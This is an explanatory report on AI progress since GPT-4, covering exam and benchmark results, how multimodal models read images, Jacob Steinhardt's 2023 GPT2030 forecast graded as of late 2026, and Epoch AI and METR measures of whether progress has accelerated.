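# AI progress since GPT-4 and the claim that AI will surpass people at processing text and images

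## What is claimed, and how it can be tested

GPT-4 is an AI model released by the American company OpenAI in March 2023. It is multimodal, meaning that it accepts more than one kind of input (text, images or both), and it produces text. At first the public could use only text input. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-4*, described image input as a research preview, and it became broadly available that September. ITPro reported in *OpenAI announces multimodal GPT-4 promising “human-level performance”* that during the launch stream, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave the model a photo of a website he had sketched and got working HTML code back.

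The most attention went to the exam results in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), for which the company gave the model about thirty exams written for people. On a simulated version of the Uniform Bar Exam, which most American states use to license lawyers, GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400, around the top 10% of test takers. Its predecessor, GPT-3.5, scored around the bottom 10%. Three months earlier, *GPT Takes the Bar Exam* (2022) had reported that GPT-3.5 scored 50.3% on the exam's multiple-choice part, where guessing earns 25%, and had predicted that a language model would pass that part in the near future.

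The other results were uneven. This selection shows where each model's score would fall among human test takers:

| Exam | GPT-4 (percentile) | GPT-3.5 (percentile) |
|---|---|---|
| GRE Verbal (graduate admissions) | ~99th | ~63rd |
| Uniform Bar Exam | ~90th | ~10th |
| GRE Quantitative | ~80th | ~25th |
| GRE Writing | ~54th | ~54th |
| AP English Literature (secondary school) | 8th–22nd | 8th–22nd |
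| AMC 10 (school mathematics contest) | 6th–12th | 10th–19th |
| Codeforces (competitive programming) | below 5th | below 5th |

GPT-4 did no better than its predecessor on the two writing-heavy exams here. It scored 30 points on the AMC 10 when given the images and 36 without them.

OpenAI reported that GPT-4 showed human-level performance on various professional and academic benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models). It also described GPT-4 as "less capable than humans in many real-world scenarios". The company noted that the model made up facts, made simple reasoning errors, did not learn from experience and had little information about events after September 2021.

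### How a model reads text and images

A language model does not work on letters or words directly. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word each. For every token the model looks up an embedding, a long list of numbers that it acquired in training. It passes the whole sequence of embeddings through its layers and computes a probability for each token that could come next:

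P(next token | all the tokens so far)

The software uses these probabilities to pick a token, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again, until the answer is complete. Developers train the model by showing it a great many documents and adjusting its internal numbers so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. OpenAI trained GPT-4 this way, then tuned it further towards answers that human raters preferred.

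OpenAI has not published how GPT-4 turns images into tokens, since its report leaves out the architecture. Developers of open models do publish this, and Alibaba's *Ovis2.5 Technical Report* (2025) clearly describes one design. The model divides the image into small patches. A neural network called an encoder converts each patch into numbers that describe its contents. In most multimodal models, a small connecting network then converts those numbers into embeddings of the same form as those for text.

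Ovis2.5 adds a step. It keeps a vocabulary of "visual words", each with an embedding e_k. For every patch, it computes the probability p_k that the patch matches visual word k, then uses the weighted average Σ p_k e_k as the patch's embedding. With or without this step, the language model predicts a text answer from the image and text tokens together.

The number of tokens per image limits how much fine detail is preserved. *Frequency-Modulated Visual Restoration for Matryoshka Large Multimodal Models* (2026) lists results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model. With 1,296 image tokens, the model scored 84.8% on TextVQA, a benchmark of questions about text in photographs. Three methods of cutting the image to 128 tokens lowered the score to between 67.0% and 77.8%. On questions about charts, the score fell further, from 86.1% to between 50% and 59%.

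GPT-4 also made mistakes with fine detail, though OpenAI did not trace them to a cause. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023), a safety document for the version with image input, the model could miss characters and mathematical symbols, fail to recognise where things were in an image, and combine two nearby labels into a term that does not exist. A tester of an app for blind users reported that it had very confidently described an item that was not on the menu.

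### Four meanings of "better than people"

Forecasts followed quickly, including Jacob Steinhardt's 2023 sketch of a future model he called GPT2030. The claim that AI will surpass people at processing text and images can mean at least four things: that models will be faster and handle more material, that they will be more accurate, that they will know more subjects, or that they will be at least as good as people at every ability. Testing each meaning requires different evidence and a different group of people for comparison, and a forecast can be right in one sense and wrong in another.

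The claim is easiest to grant for speed and volume. The larger version of GPT-4 had a context window (the most tokens a model can take into account at once) of 32,768 tokens, which OpenAI equated with about 50 pages. That is about 24,500 words, which would take an adult reading 240 words a minute about an hour and forty minutes to read. Filling the window cost about two dollars at launch prices. A company can also run many copies of a model at once, so for raw throughput it hardly matters whether the comparison is with an average adult or the fastest reader alive. But throughput alone is a weak claim, because going through text quickly doesn't require understanding it. A proper test sets a level of understanding first, then gives people and the model the same documents and questions and compares the time and money each needs to reach the same score.

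Greater accuracy means more right answers to the same questions under the same scoring. Whether a model is more accurate than people depends on which people it is compared with. Average adults are a sensible comparison for reading street signs, which almost any adult can do, but for X-rays or contracts the comparison has to be with radiologists or lawyers. Showing that a model beats the best person alive is even harder, because on most benchmarks a top expert would already be near the maximum score. OpenAI's percentiles are relative to the people who took each exam. For the bar exam, those are mostly law graduates, who know far more law than the public but far less than a good lawyer with twenty years in one specialty. The bar exam also tests answering exam questions, which is only part of what lawyers do with documents.

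The evidence for breadth of knowledge is a single model's results across many fields. GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 academic and professional subjects, while GPT-3.5 scored 70.0%. OpenAI also tested GPT-4 on machine translations of MMLU into 26 other languages, and in 24 of them it beat the best score any earlier model had reached in English. No person is good at 57 subjects in two dozen languages, so it was already plausible in 2023 that AI surpassed any individual in breadth. The claim that it surpasses a panel with one expert per subject is much stronger, and this is the relevant comparison for a hospital or law firm that can call on several specialists.

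One clear counterexample would refute the claim about every ability, and no single benchmark can establish it. It would gain support if many people tried for a long time to design text or image tasks that humans do better, and stopped finding any. The average adult is the most useful first comparison. If ordinary adults reliably beat a model at something, the claim is false in all its versions, but a model that matches them at everything would still have to match the best editor, the best radiologist and so on. GPT-4 was nowhere near this in 2023, as OpenAI effectively said in its remark about real-world scenarios. Its trouble with locations in images would have been enough to rule it out.

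### An example: reading text in photographs

Benchmarks are best suited to testing accuracy, and TextVQA shows both how they work and how they become less useful over time. *Towards VQA Models That Can Read* (Singh, Natarajan and colleagues, 2019) introduced it as a set of 45,336 questions about 28,408 photographs of things like billboards and traffic signs (VQA stands for visual question answering). A typical question is "what is the license number?", about a picture that also shows a company's name. Part of the motive was practical, since an earlier study had found that up to 21% of the questions blind people asked about their surroundings involved reading text.

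For comparison with models, the researchers also measured a human baseline, which is the score that a stated group of people reached on a benchmark under stated conditions. Paid online workers scored 85.01% on the validation questions, which developers use to check their models, and 86.79% on the separate test questions. The best model the researchers tested, one of their own design, scored 26.56% on validation. Singh and colleagues thought it "hopelessly implausible" that all the skills involved, from finding the text to working out which piece of it answers the question, would emerge in one undivided network that learned only from its scores on such questions. They gave their own model a separate text-recognition program.

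Four years later, Google's report *Gemini* (2023) listed GPT-4 with vision at 78.0% on the validation questions and Gemini Ultra at 82.3%. Gemini Ultra worked from pixels alone, with no text-recognition program attached. General-purpose models had reached more than nine tenths of the human score, compared with under a third for the best model in the 2019 paper. They had also trained on far more than TextVQA scores, so the doubt of 2019, taken literally, still stands. The seven-point gap between GPT-4 and people is too large to be chance, because with 5,000 validation questions, the choice of questions shifts a score of around 85% by only about one point either way.

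People score 85% on TextVQA, and part of the missing 15% is disagreement among people who can all read. Ten people answered each question, and under the usual rule an answer gets full credit if at least three of them gave it and partial credit if one or two did. All ten agreed on only 22.8% of the questions. A person can therefore read a sign perfectly and still lose points for wording the answer in an unusual way. Scores also depend a good deal on the scoring rule. On ST-VQA, a similar benchmark with a stricter rule, people scored 78.16%. *Multimodal grid features and cell pointers for Scene Text Visual Question Answering* (2020) noted that TextVQA's ten answers per question make its rule more flexible.

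Flawed questions and incomplete answer lists put a practical ceiling on TextVQA scores well below 100%. *CHIRP* (Roger, Humane and colleagues, 2025) reports a manual check of 100 random TextVQA questions. Five were too vague or did not require reading, which implies that between 0.7% and 9.3% of the full set has these problems. The check also found questions whose listed answers left out other valid ones.

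By August 2025 models had reached that region. A comparison in *InternVL3.5* (2025), the report on a family of open models, gives a best score of 85.5%, with several other models between 84% and 85%. One of those, at 84.9%, has about 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) and scores slightly higher than a model with 241 billion. The benchmark is saturated, meaning that the best models score so close to its ceiling that it no longer tells them apart. In the same comparison, GPT-4o, which OpenAI released a year after GPT-4, scored 77.4% on TextVQA, a little below GPT-4 with vision, although it did better on all eight of the other tests of charts, diagrams and documents. GPT-4o probably scored lower because it phrased its answers differently, not because it was worse at reading signs.

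The other common way for a benchmark to become unreliable is contamination, which means that its questions or answers were in a model's training data. The model may then be recalling an answer when it appears to work one out. A minority of the exam questions used to test GPT-4 were in its training data, so OpenAI scored each exam again without those questions and reported the lower of the two scores. It also discovered that parts of BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks, were in the training data, and it dropped that benchmark from the report. Such checks catch only the overlap they are designed to find, and outsiders without access to the training data have to rely on indirect evidence. *Notes on Applicability of GPT-4 to Document Understanding* (2024) looked for such evidence on benchmarks of scanned documents and found signs of possible contamination in the text-only versions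 of GPT-4.

GPT-4's 78% on TextVQA may also reflect contamination, because it was measured on the validation set, whose questions and answers have been on the public web since 2019. Contamination would have raised the score and unusual phrasing would have lowered it, so the real gap in reading ability between GPT-4 and people could have been larger or smaller than seven points.

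## The 2023 forecast of superhuman information processing

In June 2023, less than three months after GPT-4 came out, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt published a forecast of what large AI models would be like in 2030. He expected a model he called GPT2030 to be superhuman at finding patterns in large collections of text, recalling facts, coding, hacking and mathematics, and perhaps at designing proteins. It would process information about five times as fast as a person, run as over a million copies that share what they learn, and train on kinds of data well beyond text and images. He gave numbers and ranges for much of this, so readers can check the forecast.

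### Zeroth-order and first-order forecasts

Steinhardt's starting point was that machine learning kept surprising people, including him and many competitive forecasters. He blamed the usual method, which he called zeroth-order forecasting, of looking at the best current systems and adding whatever improvement feels reasonable. He preferred first-order forecasting, which means measuring the past rate of progress, extending it, and then considering why it might slow down or speed up.

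The terms come from calculus. Steinhardt's lecture notes, *Forecasting Zeroth and First Order*, give a slightly different definition of the zeroth-order kind, in which the forecaster simply assumes that things will stay as they have been. For a quantity x at time t, and a forecast h years ahead:

- zeroth order: x(t + h) ≈ x(t)
- first order: x(t + h) ≈ x(t) + h × (the recent rate of change)

If the quantity grows by a steady percentage, the forecaster draws the line through its logarithm instead.

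Neither assuming no change nor extending a trend is always the better way to forecast. The United States deported 332,227 people in 2016 and 337,287 in 2018, so assuming no change would have worked very well. In February 2020 the same assumption about hospital beds would have been disastrous, while a line through the logarithm of Covid cases predicted them well until the end of March. But that line also implied that everyone in the world would catch the virus within about four months. Fast growth tends to run into limits, and it is hard to predict when, but Steinhardt thought most people underestimate how long trends last.

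### The grounds for the claim about reading and recall

Steinhardt's evidence on recall was GPT-4's score of 86% on the MMLU exams. Even allowing for some contamination, he thought GPT-4's knowledge was probably broader than any living person's.

For reading, he noted that context windows had passed 100,000 tokens and were still growing. He also cited Zhong and colleagues, who had used GPT-3 to build a system that found and described several previously unknown patterns in large text datasets. Based on trends in a related task from work by Bills and colleagues, he thought models would soon be superhuman at finding and describing such patterns.

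This case is weaker than the one he made for mathematics, where Google's Minerva model had reached 50% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and scores had risen by more than 30 points in a year. For reading, he had no series of scores to extrapolate and no human baseline, so his prediction was mostly a judgement, although it appeared in a first-order forecast.

### Words per minute

To compare speeds, Steinhardt took human thought to run at 380 words a minute. People read at about 300 words a minute and speak at about 160. The 380 figure is an estimate for "elliptic" thought, the flashes of words in which people think. The choice matters because, in the same research, the estimate was about 4,200 words a minute once those flashes are expanded into full sentences. A model at five times 380 words a minute would be less than half as fast as a person by that standard.

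To measure the models' speed, he and a colleague asked each one to count upwards and timed how long it took to produce a set number of tokens. In April 2023, GPT-4 produced 493 tokens a minute. At four tokens to three words, that is about 370 words a minute, almost exactly human speed. GPT-3.5 produced about 1,200 words a minute.

His median forecast for 2030 was five times human speed, with a 25% chance of less than 0.5 times and a 25% chance of more than 20 times. He chose five because he thought higher speeds would bring diminishing practical benefits.

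A developer can also make a model faster by splitting one copy across many chips. Steinhardt described a scheme that replaces k³ ordinary copies with a single copy running k² times as fast, which reduces total output by a factor of k. With k = 5, a model that ran at five times human speed would run 25 times faster, or 125 times human speed, and each word would cost five times as much.

### Years of work

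A company that has trained a model still owns, or rents, the chips that trained it, and can use them to run copies. Steinhardt estimated how much work this would allow, starting from GPT-3:

1. Training GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10²³ arithmetic operations. A forward pass, which is one run of the network and yields one token, takes about 3.5 × 10¹¹. The training budget would therefore pay for about 9 × 10¹¹ forward passes.
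2. A person thinking 380 words a minute gets through about 500 tokens a minute. Dividing 9 × 10¹¹ by 500 gives 1.8 billion minutes, or about 3,400 years.
3. For 2030 he assumed a training run of 10²⁸ operations, about 33,000 times GPT-3's. This lies midway, on a logarithmic scale, between a projection of 4.7 × 10²⁸ by Besiroglu and colleagues and an estimate of 2.3 × 10²⁷ on the forecasting site Metaculus.
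4. Under the Chinchilla scaling law, a rule for dividing a training budget between model size and data, the cost of a forward pass grows only with the square root of training compute. The number of forward passes that the budget buys therefore also grows with the square root, which is about 180. That gives 620,000 years.
5. GPT-3 was about four times larger than ideal for its budget. Correcting for this gives 2.5 million years.
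6. Developers might run short of good text, which would hold the growth in step 4 below 180. He guessed about 100, and gave a final estimate of 1.8 million years, with a range of 0.4 to 10 million.

The last step is slightly imprecise, since 3,400 × 4 × 100 is 1.4 million, but the difference is small compared with the width of the range. The estimate also counts a year as 8,760 hours, with no time for sleep. In working years of 2,000 hours, it comes to nearly 8 million.

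Steinhardt added that GPT2030 could do all this work in 2.4 months because it would run at five times human speed. This doesn't follow from the training budget alone. Elsewhere he assumed that training would last up to 1.2 years. If it took that long, the same chips would need 1.2 years for that many forward passes, however fast each copy ran. Finishing in 2.4 months would take about six times as many chips, though he noted that a company could buy more.

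A reader, Tom Davidson, caught a related mistake in the post, which Steinhardt corrected. Steinhardt had written that 360,000 copies at 125 times human speed could each do a year's work in three days. Davidson pointed out that this assumed extra compute that Steinhardt hadn't accounted for. Under Steinhardt's rule, one copy at that speed replaces 125 copies at human speed, so 1.8 million copies become 14,400.

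His estimate for learning was more speculative. Copies of a model have identical internal numbers, so a developer can average what each copy has learned and apply the result to all of them. A million copies learning at human speed would gain roughly 2,500 years of experience a day. One commenter objected that this differs from 2,500 years of human learning, because a person looks for gaps in their own knowledge and follows a subject for years, while a model in this scheme learns from whatever its users ask. That seems right, so the figure measures how much data a model would receive more than how much it would learn from it.

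### Limits he expected

Steinhardt warned against picturing GPT2030 as a sped-up human, because its mix of strengths and weaknesses would differ from a person's. Evolution prepared people to see and move, but not to prove theorems. He therefore expected that by the time models reached human level at tasks like video recognition, they would already be superhuman at mathematics, programming and hacking.

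He also expected limited autonomy to hold models back. In 2023 they could reason for a few thousand tokens before getting stuck. He guessed, very roughly, that in 2030 a model could do several days' worth of human work before a person had to reset or steer it. At five times human speed, a person would have to step in every several hours. He expected work that depends on slow physical experiments to stay slow.

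### How the predictions stand in December 2026

Steinhardt doesn't appear to have graded the forecast himself. His LessWrong posts up to March 2025, under the username jsteinhardt, include a review of his earlier forecasting contest and several essays about the dangers of a GPT2030, but none of them grades the forecast. The target year is still more than three years away, so predictions that haven't come true yet still could.

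The predictions about reading and recall are the hardest to score. The amount of text a model can take in at once has grown. Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models*, from a company that tests AI systems, lists one model with a context window of 10 million tokens and others with 1 million. Ten million tokens is about 7.5 million words, and an adult reading 240 words a minute would need about thirteen 40-hour weeks to read that much. Models also read much faster than they write, because they can process the tokens of a prompt in parallel. Steinhardt's comparison of writing speeds therefore understates their advantage at reading. But their accuracy often falls as texts get longer.

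Steinhardt was very probably right that models know more facts than any person, but they also answer questions when they don't know the answer. This has been a bigger problem than the one raised by a commenter in 2023, who wondered whether a model trained to predict human writing would just get better at making human mistakes. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a hallucination rate of 51% on its test of factual knowledge, down from 92% for the model before it. Of the questions a model doesn't get right, this is the share it answers wrongly instead of admitting ignorance. A person who can't remember a date will often say so, and on a test that penalises wrong answers this could make up for a good deal of missing knowledge.

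Speed is much easier to check. The table converts published speeds into multiples of 380 words a minute. Steinhardt suspected that his ratio of four tokens to three words overstated the models' speed and that two tokens a word might be closer, so the last column uses that second ratio.

| Model | Tokens per second | Times human speed (4 tokens = 3 words) | Times human speed (2 tokens = 1 word) |
|---|---|---|---|
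| GPT-4, April 2023 | 8.2 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 52.8 | 6.3 | 4.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 54 | 6.4 | 4.3 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 62.2 | 7.4 | 4.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | up to 81 | up to 9.6 | up to 6.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, fast mode | up to 202 | up to 24 | up to 16 |

The speed for Opus 5 is from *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, the speed for Astra is from Artificial Analysis, and the speed for Fable 5.1 is from Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1*. The last two rows are based on figures from a November post by the blogger thezvi. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* reports that Fable 5.2 writes up to 30% faster than Fable 5.1, and that customers can make it 2.5 times faster again for double the price.

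So ordinary speeds are already close to or above the median forecast for 2030. Customers, at least, get less extra speed for their money than Steinhardt expected. Under his rule, doubling the cost gives four times the speed, while Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sells 2.5 times the speed.

Words per minute is also a poor measure of how much work a model does per minute. Artificial Analysis found that Astra and Fable 5.1 scored the same on its main index, but Astra used 27,000 tokens per task and Fable used 78,000. At the speeds in the table, Astra would write for about 8 minutes per task and Fable for about 21, even though Fable writes faster.

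The forecast has done best in mathematics, where it was, if anything, too cautious. Steinhardt quoted a Metaculus median of 2028 for an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. In July 2025 OpenAI announced a gold-level result from an experimental reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei, quoted in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025), said the model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or internet access, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. Google DeepMind also reached gold level, and *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) gives both companies' scores as 35 out of 42.

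A year later, models from two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, got full marks. The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026) reports that only seven of the 666 human contestants did the same.

The median forecast was about three years too late if any AI counts. However, Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021) covers only open-source AI, which the 2025 winners were not. That question was still open in autumn 2025, with an estimate of August 2026.

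Steinhardt also quoted median forecasts for two benchmarks. Forecasters expected 92% on MATH by 2025, and OpenAI reported 94.8% for its o1 model in September 2024. The forecast for APPS, a set of programming problems, was 80% in 2027. Developers have largely stopped reporting APPS scores in favour of harder tests, so it may never be clear whether that forecast was right.

His own prediction gave 50% odds that GPT2030 would prove more of five randomly chosen theorems from a combinatorics journal, and prove them faster, than the median mathematician at the University of California, San Diego. Research results bear on this more directly than olympiad problems, which have known solutions that a teenager can find in an afternoon. In Planned Obsolescence's *hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forecaster revisited predictions made that January, including one that AI would not get a paper into a top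 mathematics journal that year. By summer AI had proved dozens of esoteric theorems, and the forecaster thought the prediction had clearly failed, although the case was more ambiguous on a closer look.

The most technical objection in the comments on Steinhardt's post was about this kind of reasoning. A critic cited experiments in which transformers, the type of network behind GPT-4, failed to learn certain formal languages and picked up shortcuts for multi-step problems instead of the general method. The critic argued that more data and computing power would not fix this, and did not believe the superhuman predictions. Others replied that the experiments did not reflect how people use the models, for example with other software around them, and that researchers had seven years to find better designs. The findings may well be correct for the networks tested, but the olympiad results and the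 new theorems show that they were a poor basis for predicting what models could later do in mathematics.

The most striking example of coding and autonomy comes from Anthropic. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that an engineer asked Fable 5.2 to design a prototype operating system, starting from an empty folder. The model coordinated more than 1,000 copies working on parts of the job, ran around the clock for eight days and produced a system that boots on a laptop. At six times human speed, eight days is equivalent to over 1,100 hours of human work even for a single copy, far more than the "several days" in the forecast.

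It is one demonstration, chosen by the company that sells the model, and software is a favourable field. Steinhardt had predicted that models would do best on work that splits into parts and gives automatic feedback, as software does. Still, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* advertises the company's current models for tasks that take days, so Anthropic at least intends this to be normal use. One commenter had argued in 2023 that once models could work reliably for a day on many kinds of task, they would very quickly learn to work for weeks and months. Another thought that people would need to check in anyway, because a model loses track of what people currently want.

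The forecast for hacking also seems to be on course. Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 with fewer safeguards, and Hindustan Times reports that organisations have to apply for access to use it for cybersecurity. Anthropic evidently thinks the model's hacking ability is dangerous. Several of Steinhardt's readers expected defenders to gain more than attackers, since they can search their own code for flaws first. Others answered that many devices run for years without updates. They disagreed about the consequences, but both sides could accept that models will find flaws better than people do.

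It is too early to judge the estimate of 1.8 million years, which depends on training runs reaching 10²⁸ operations. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* estimates that by the end of 2025 no leading company had done a training run substantially larger than the one for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. The project stresses that it is very unsure, because companies keep these numbers private. If the project is right, growth in the largest runs paused for most of a year, which a first-order forecast would have missed.

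AI models do not yet share learning in the way Steinhardt described. Claude Opus 5 has a knowledge cutoff of May 2026, which suggests that Anthropic still trains a model, releases it and then trains another, instead of updating all copies daily from their conversations.

His predicted order of abilities has been largely accurate so far. Models became superhuman at much of mathematics while ordinary adults still beat them on some tests of understanding scenes and video. He expected physical skills to come later, and gave a 40% chance that by 2030 a general-purpose model could assemble a scale-model Ferrari by itself. That estimate now looks rather low. On RoboDojo, a test with a simulated two-armed robot, Fable 5.1 scored 27.6% in September 2026 and Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% in November.

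## Whether AI progress has sped up since GPT-4

A first-order forecast needs a measured rate of progress, and a single benchmark can rarely provide one for long. On a hard benchmark, weak models all score near zero, even if some are better than others. Most benchmarks become saturated within a few years, and some within months.

Researchers have had to combine many sets of tasks into one long series to find out whether progress has sped up since GPT-4. The two best-known attempts are the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, and the time horizon, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Both show faster progress since 2024, but it is much less clear whether progress on images has sped up too.

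### One scale for many benchmarks

The method behind the ECI comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, who adapted a technique that examiners use to compare students who sat different exams. It gives each model m an ability C, and each benchmark b a difficulty D and a slope α. A logistic curve, which is shaped like a stretched S, links them:

expected score of m on b = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

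A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how fast the score changes around that point.

Epoch AI illustrates this with two benchmarks of the same difficulty, 145.4. WeirdML, a set of machine-learning programming tasks, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. A model with an ECI of 150 is 4.6 points above both. For WeirdML, 0.08 × 4.6 = 0.368, and the formula gives a score of 59%. For ARC-AGI, 0.21 × 4.6 = 0.966, which gives 72%.

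| Model's ECI | Expected score on WeirdML | Expected score on ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

A model needs about 35 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only 13 to do so on ARC-AGI. The same gain in percentage points can therefore represent very different amounts of progress.

A program searches for the model abilities and benchmark difficulties that best reproduce all the known scores at once. This works because the tests overlap. If one model has taken benchmarks 1 and 2, and another has taken 2 and 3, the two can be compared through benchmark 2. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and the index now combines 41 benchmarks. The program doesn't use release dates or computing power, so the method doesn't build in any trend over time.

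The index's units are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150. On that scale, GPT-4 scores about 126. According to Epoch AI's guide to the index, a 10-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale.

That last property depends on assuming that every benchmark follows the same kind of curve. If someone stretched the top of the scale and bent the curves to match, the same scores would fit just as well, but recent progress would look faster. A second measure with its own units is therefore helpful.

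METR measures a task's difficulty by the time a human expert needs for it. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that METR combined three sets of tasks because no single set was easy enough for the models of 2019 and hard enough for those of 2025. The tasks range from 66 small steps in software work, which take a person 1 to 30 seconds each, to research problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours.

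According to METR results listed by Epoch AI, GPT-4 had a time horizon of about 5 minutes, GPT-5 had one of 2 hours 17 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, had one of 4 hours 49 minutes. The newest estimates are also the least certain, with a range for Opus 4.5 from under 2 hours to over 20 hours.

The two measures agree fairly well. Ho and colleagues found that a model's ability score accounted for about 85% of the variation in the logarithm of its time horizon.

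### The change of pace in 2024

Epoch AI tracked the highest ECI score at each date from December 2021 to December 2025, a record that 17 models held in turn. It then fitted two straight lines that meet at a break, and tried 5,000 possible dates for it. The lines fit best with the break on 8 April 2024. The top score rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year after it.

The 90% intervals for these figures are 6 to 11 points a year for the earlier pace and 13 to 18 for the later one, and the speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3.1 times. The break could have come at any time from March 2023 to August 2024. When Epoch AI drew 2,000 random resamples of the data, two trend lines did better than one in 80% to 90% of them, depending on how heavily the test penalised the extra complexity. This is good evidence of a change, but it isn't conclusive.

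The same analysis of METR's time horizon found a 40% speed-up in October 2024. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a larger change, from a doubling every seven months in METR's original trend to one about every three and a half months among models released since 2024. According to a rule of thumb from the ECI's launch, 5 points correspond to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. This implies a similar change, from a doubling about every seven months at 8.3 points a year to one about every four months at 15.5 points a year.

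GPT-4 was well ahead of its time, and Claude 3 Opus, which took the record almost a year later, beat it by only 0.3 points in Epoch AI's more recent data. Progress measured from GPT-4 therefore starts with a nearly flat year, which may be why the estimated break falls in April 2024, five months before OpenAI released the first reasoning models.

### Eight curves and four measures

Curves other than two joined lines can also describe a speed-up. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in April, compared eight curves on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index of results on WeirdML V2. In the formulas below, y is the measure, t is time, and the other letters are constants chosen to fit the data.

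| Curve | Formula | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | y = a + bt | Steady pace throughout |
| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models, another for the rest | A possible jump and a new steady pace |
| Piecewise line | A line with at most one break | The pace changes once, at the best-fitting date |
| Log-augmented line | y = a + t(b + c ln t) | The pace rises, but ever more slowly |
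| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | The pace rises by a fixed amount each year |
| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p > 1 | The pace rises as a power of time |
| Exponential | y = a + be^(ct) | The pace rises by a fixed percentage each year |
| Hyperbolic | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | The measure becomes infinite at a finite date |

A more flexible curve will usually fit past data better, even when it predicts badly. Epoch AI therefore fitted each curve to only the earlier models, measured its errors in predicting later ones, then added one more model to the fit and repeated the test. It had decided in advance to judge the curves mainly by their errors over the following six months. It also ran the test with four ways of choosing and spacing the data, such as using only record-setting models or all the main releases from three large companies, and the overall conclusions stayed the same.

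Progress had clearly sped up on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. Fitting separate trends to reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions overall. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. But several other accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures. The study is therefore strong evidence that the pace rose, but much weaker evidence about whether it has settled at a new level or is still rising.

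The cause is also less specific than the name "reasoning split" suggests. Developers made three changes within a few months: they began having models write out their reasoning, spent more computing power on each answer, and used more reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems and the developer's software strengthens whatever led to good results. Epoch AI can't separate the effects of the three changes.

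A single straight line gave the best predictions on WeirdML V2. Models get five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers haven't focused on training for such conditions. There was also only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the analysis could easily have missed a modest speed-up. Even so, the result is some evidence against explaining faster progress by automatic checking alone, because a program can score WeirdML answers too. What developers choose to train for probably also matters.

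Epoch AI updated the ECI part of this work with data from September 2026. The record among reasoning models had risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for other models. The reasoning record was still following a linear trend in June 2026, when Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 and the trend line was at 162.0. No model released by mid-August beat Fable 5, and by then the trend line had passed 164. That period is too short to indicate a slowdown, since OpenAI's o1 had earlier held the record for three and a half months.

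So the overall record sped up although neither group of models did. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) describes a similar pattern in AI companies' combined revenue, which grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic's about 10-fold, and total growth sped up as Anthropic's share rose. This kind of speed-up ends once the faster group makes up the whole total. Reasoning models already hold every recent ECI record, so any further acceleration would need a new cause.

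### The case for a slowdown

Many people drew the opposite conclusion at the time. In November 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Bloomberg reported similar disappointments at Google and Anthropic. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Reuters that the gains from making the main training run bigger had levelled off.

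OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. In Epoch AI's data it scored 137.6, about 2 points above the trend for models without reasoning. But o1, a reasoning model OpenAI had released ten weeks earlier, scored 142.7. GPT-4.5 was a reasonable next step for models without reasoning, and it looked poor because reasoning models were improving faster.

The reports were therefore largely right about bigger training runs but wrong about where AI in general was heading. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (2025), Bengio, Clare and Prunkl wrote that the year's improvements had come largely without larger runs. Since the start of the year, the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, had risen from about 5% to about 25%. On FrontierMath, whose problems can take experts days, it had risen from about 10% to 25%.

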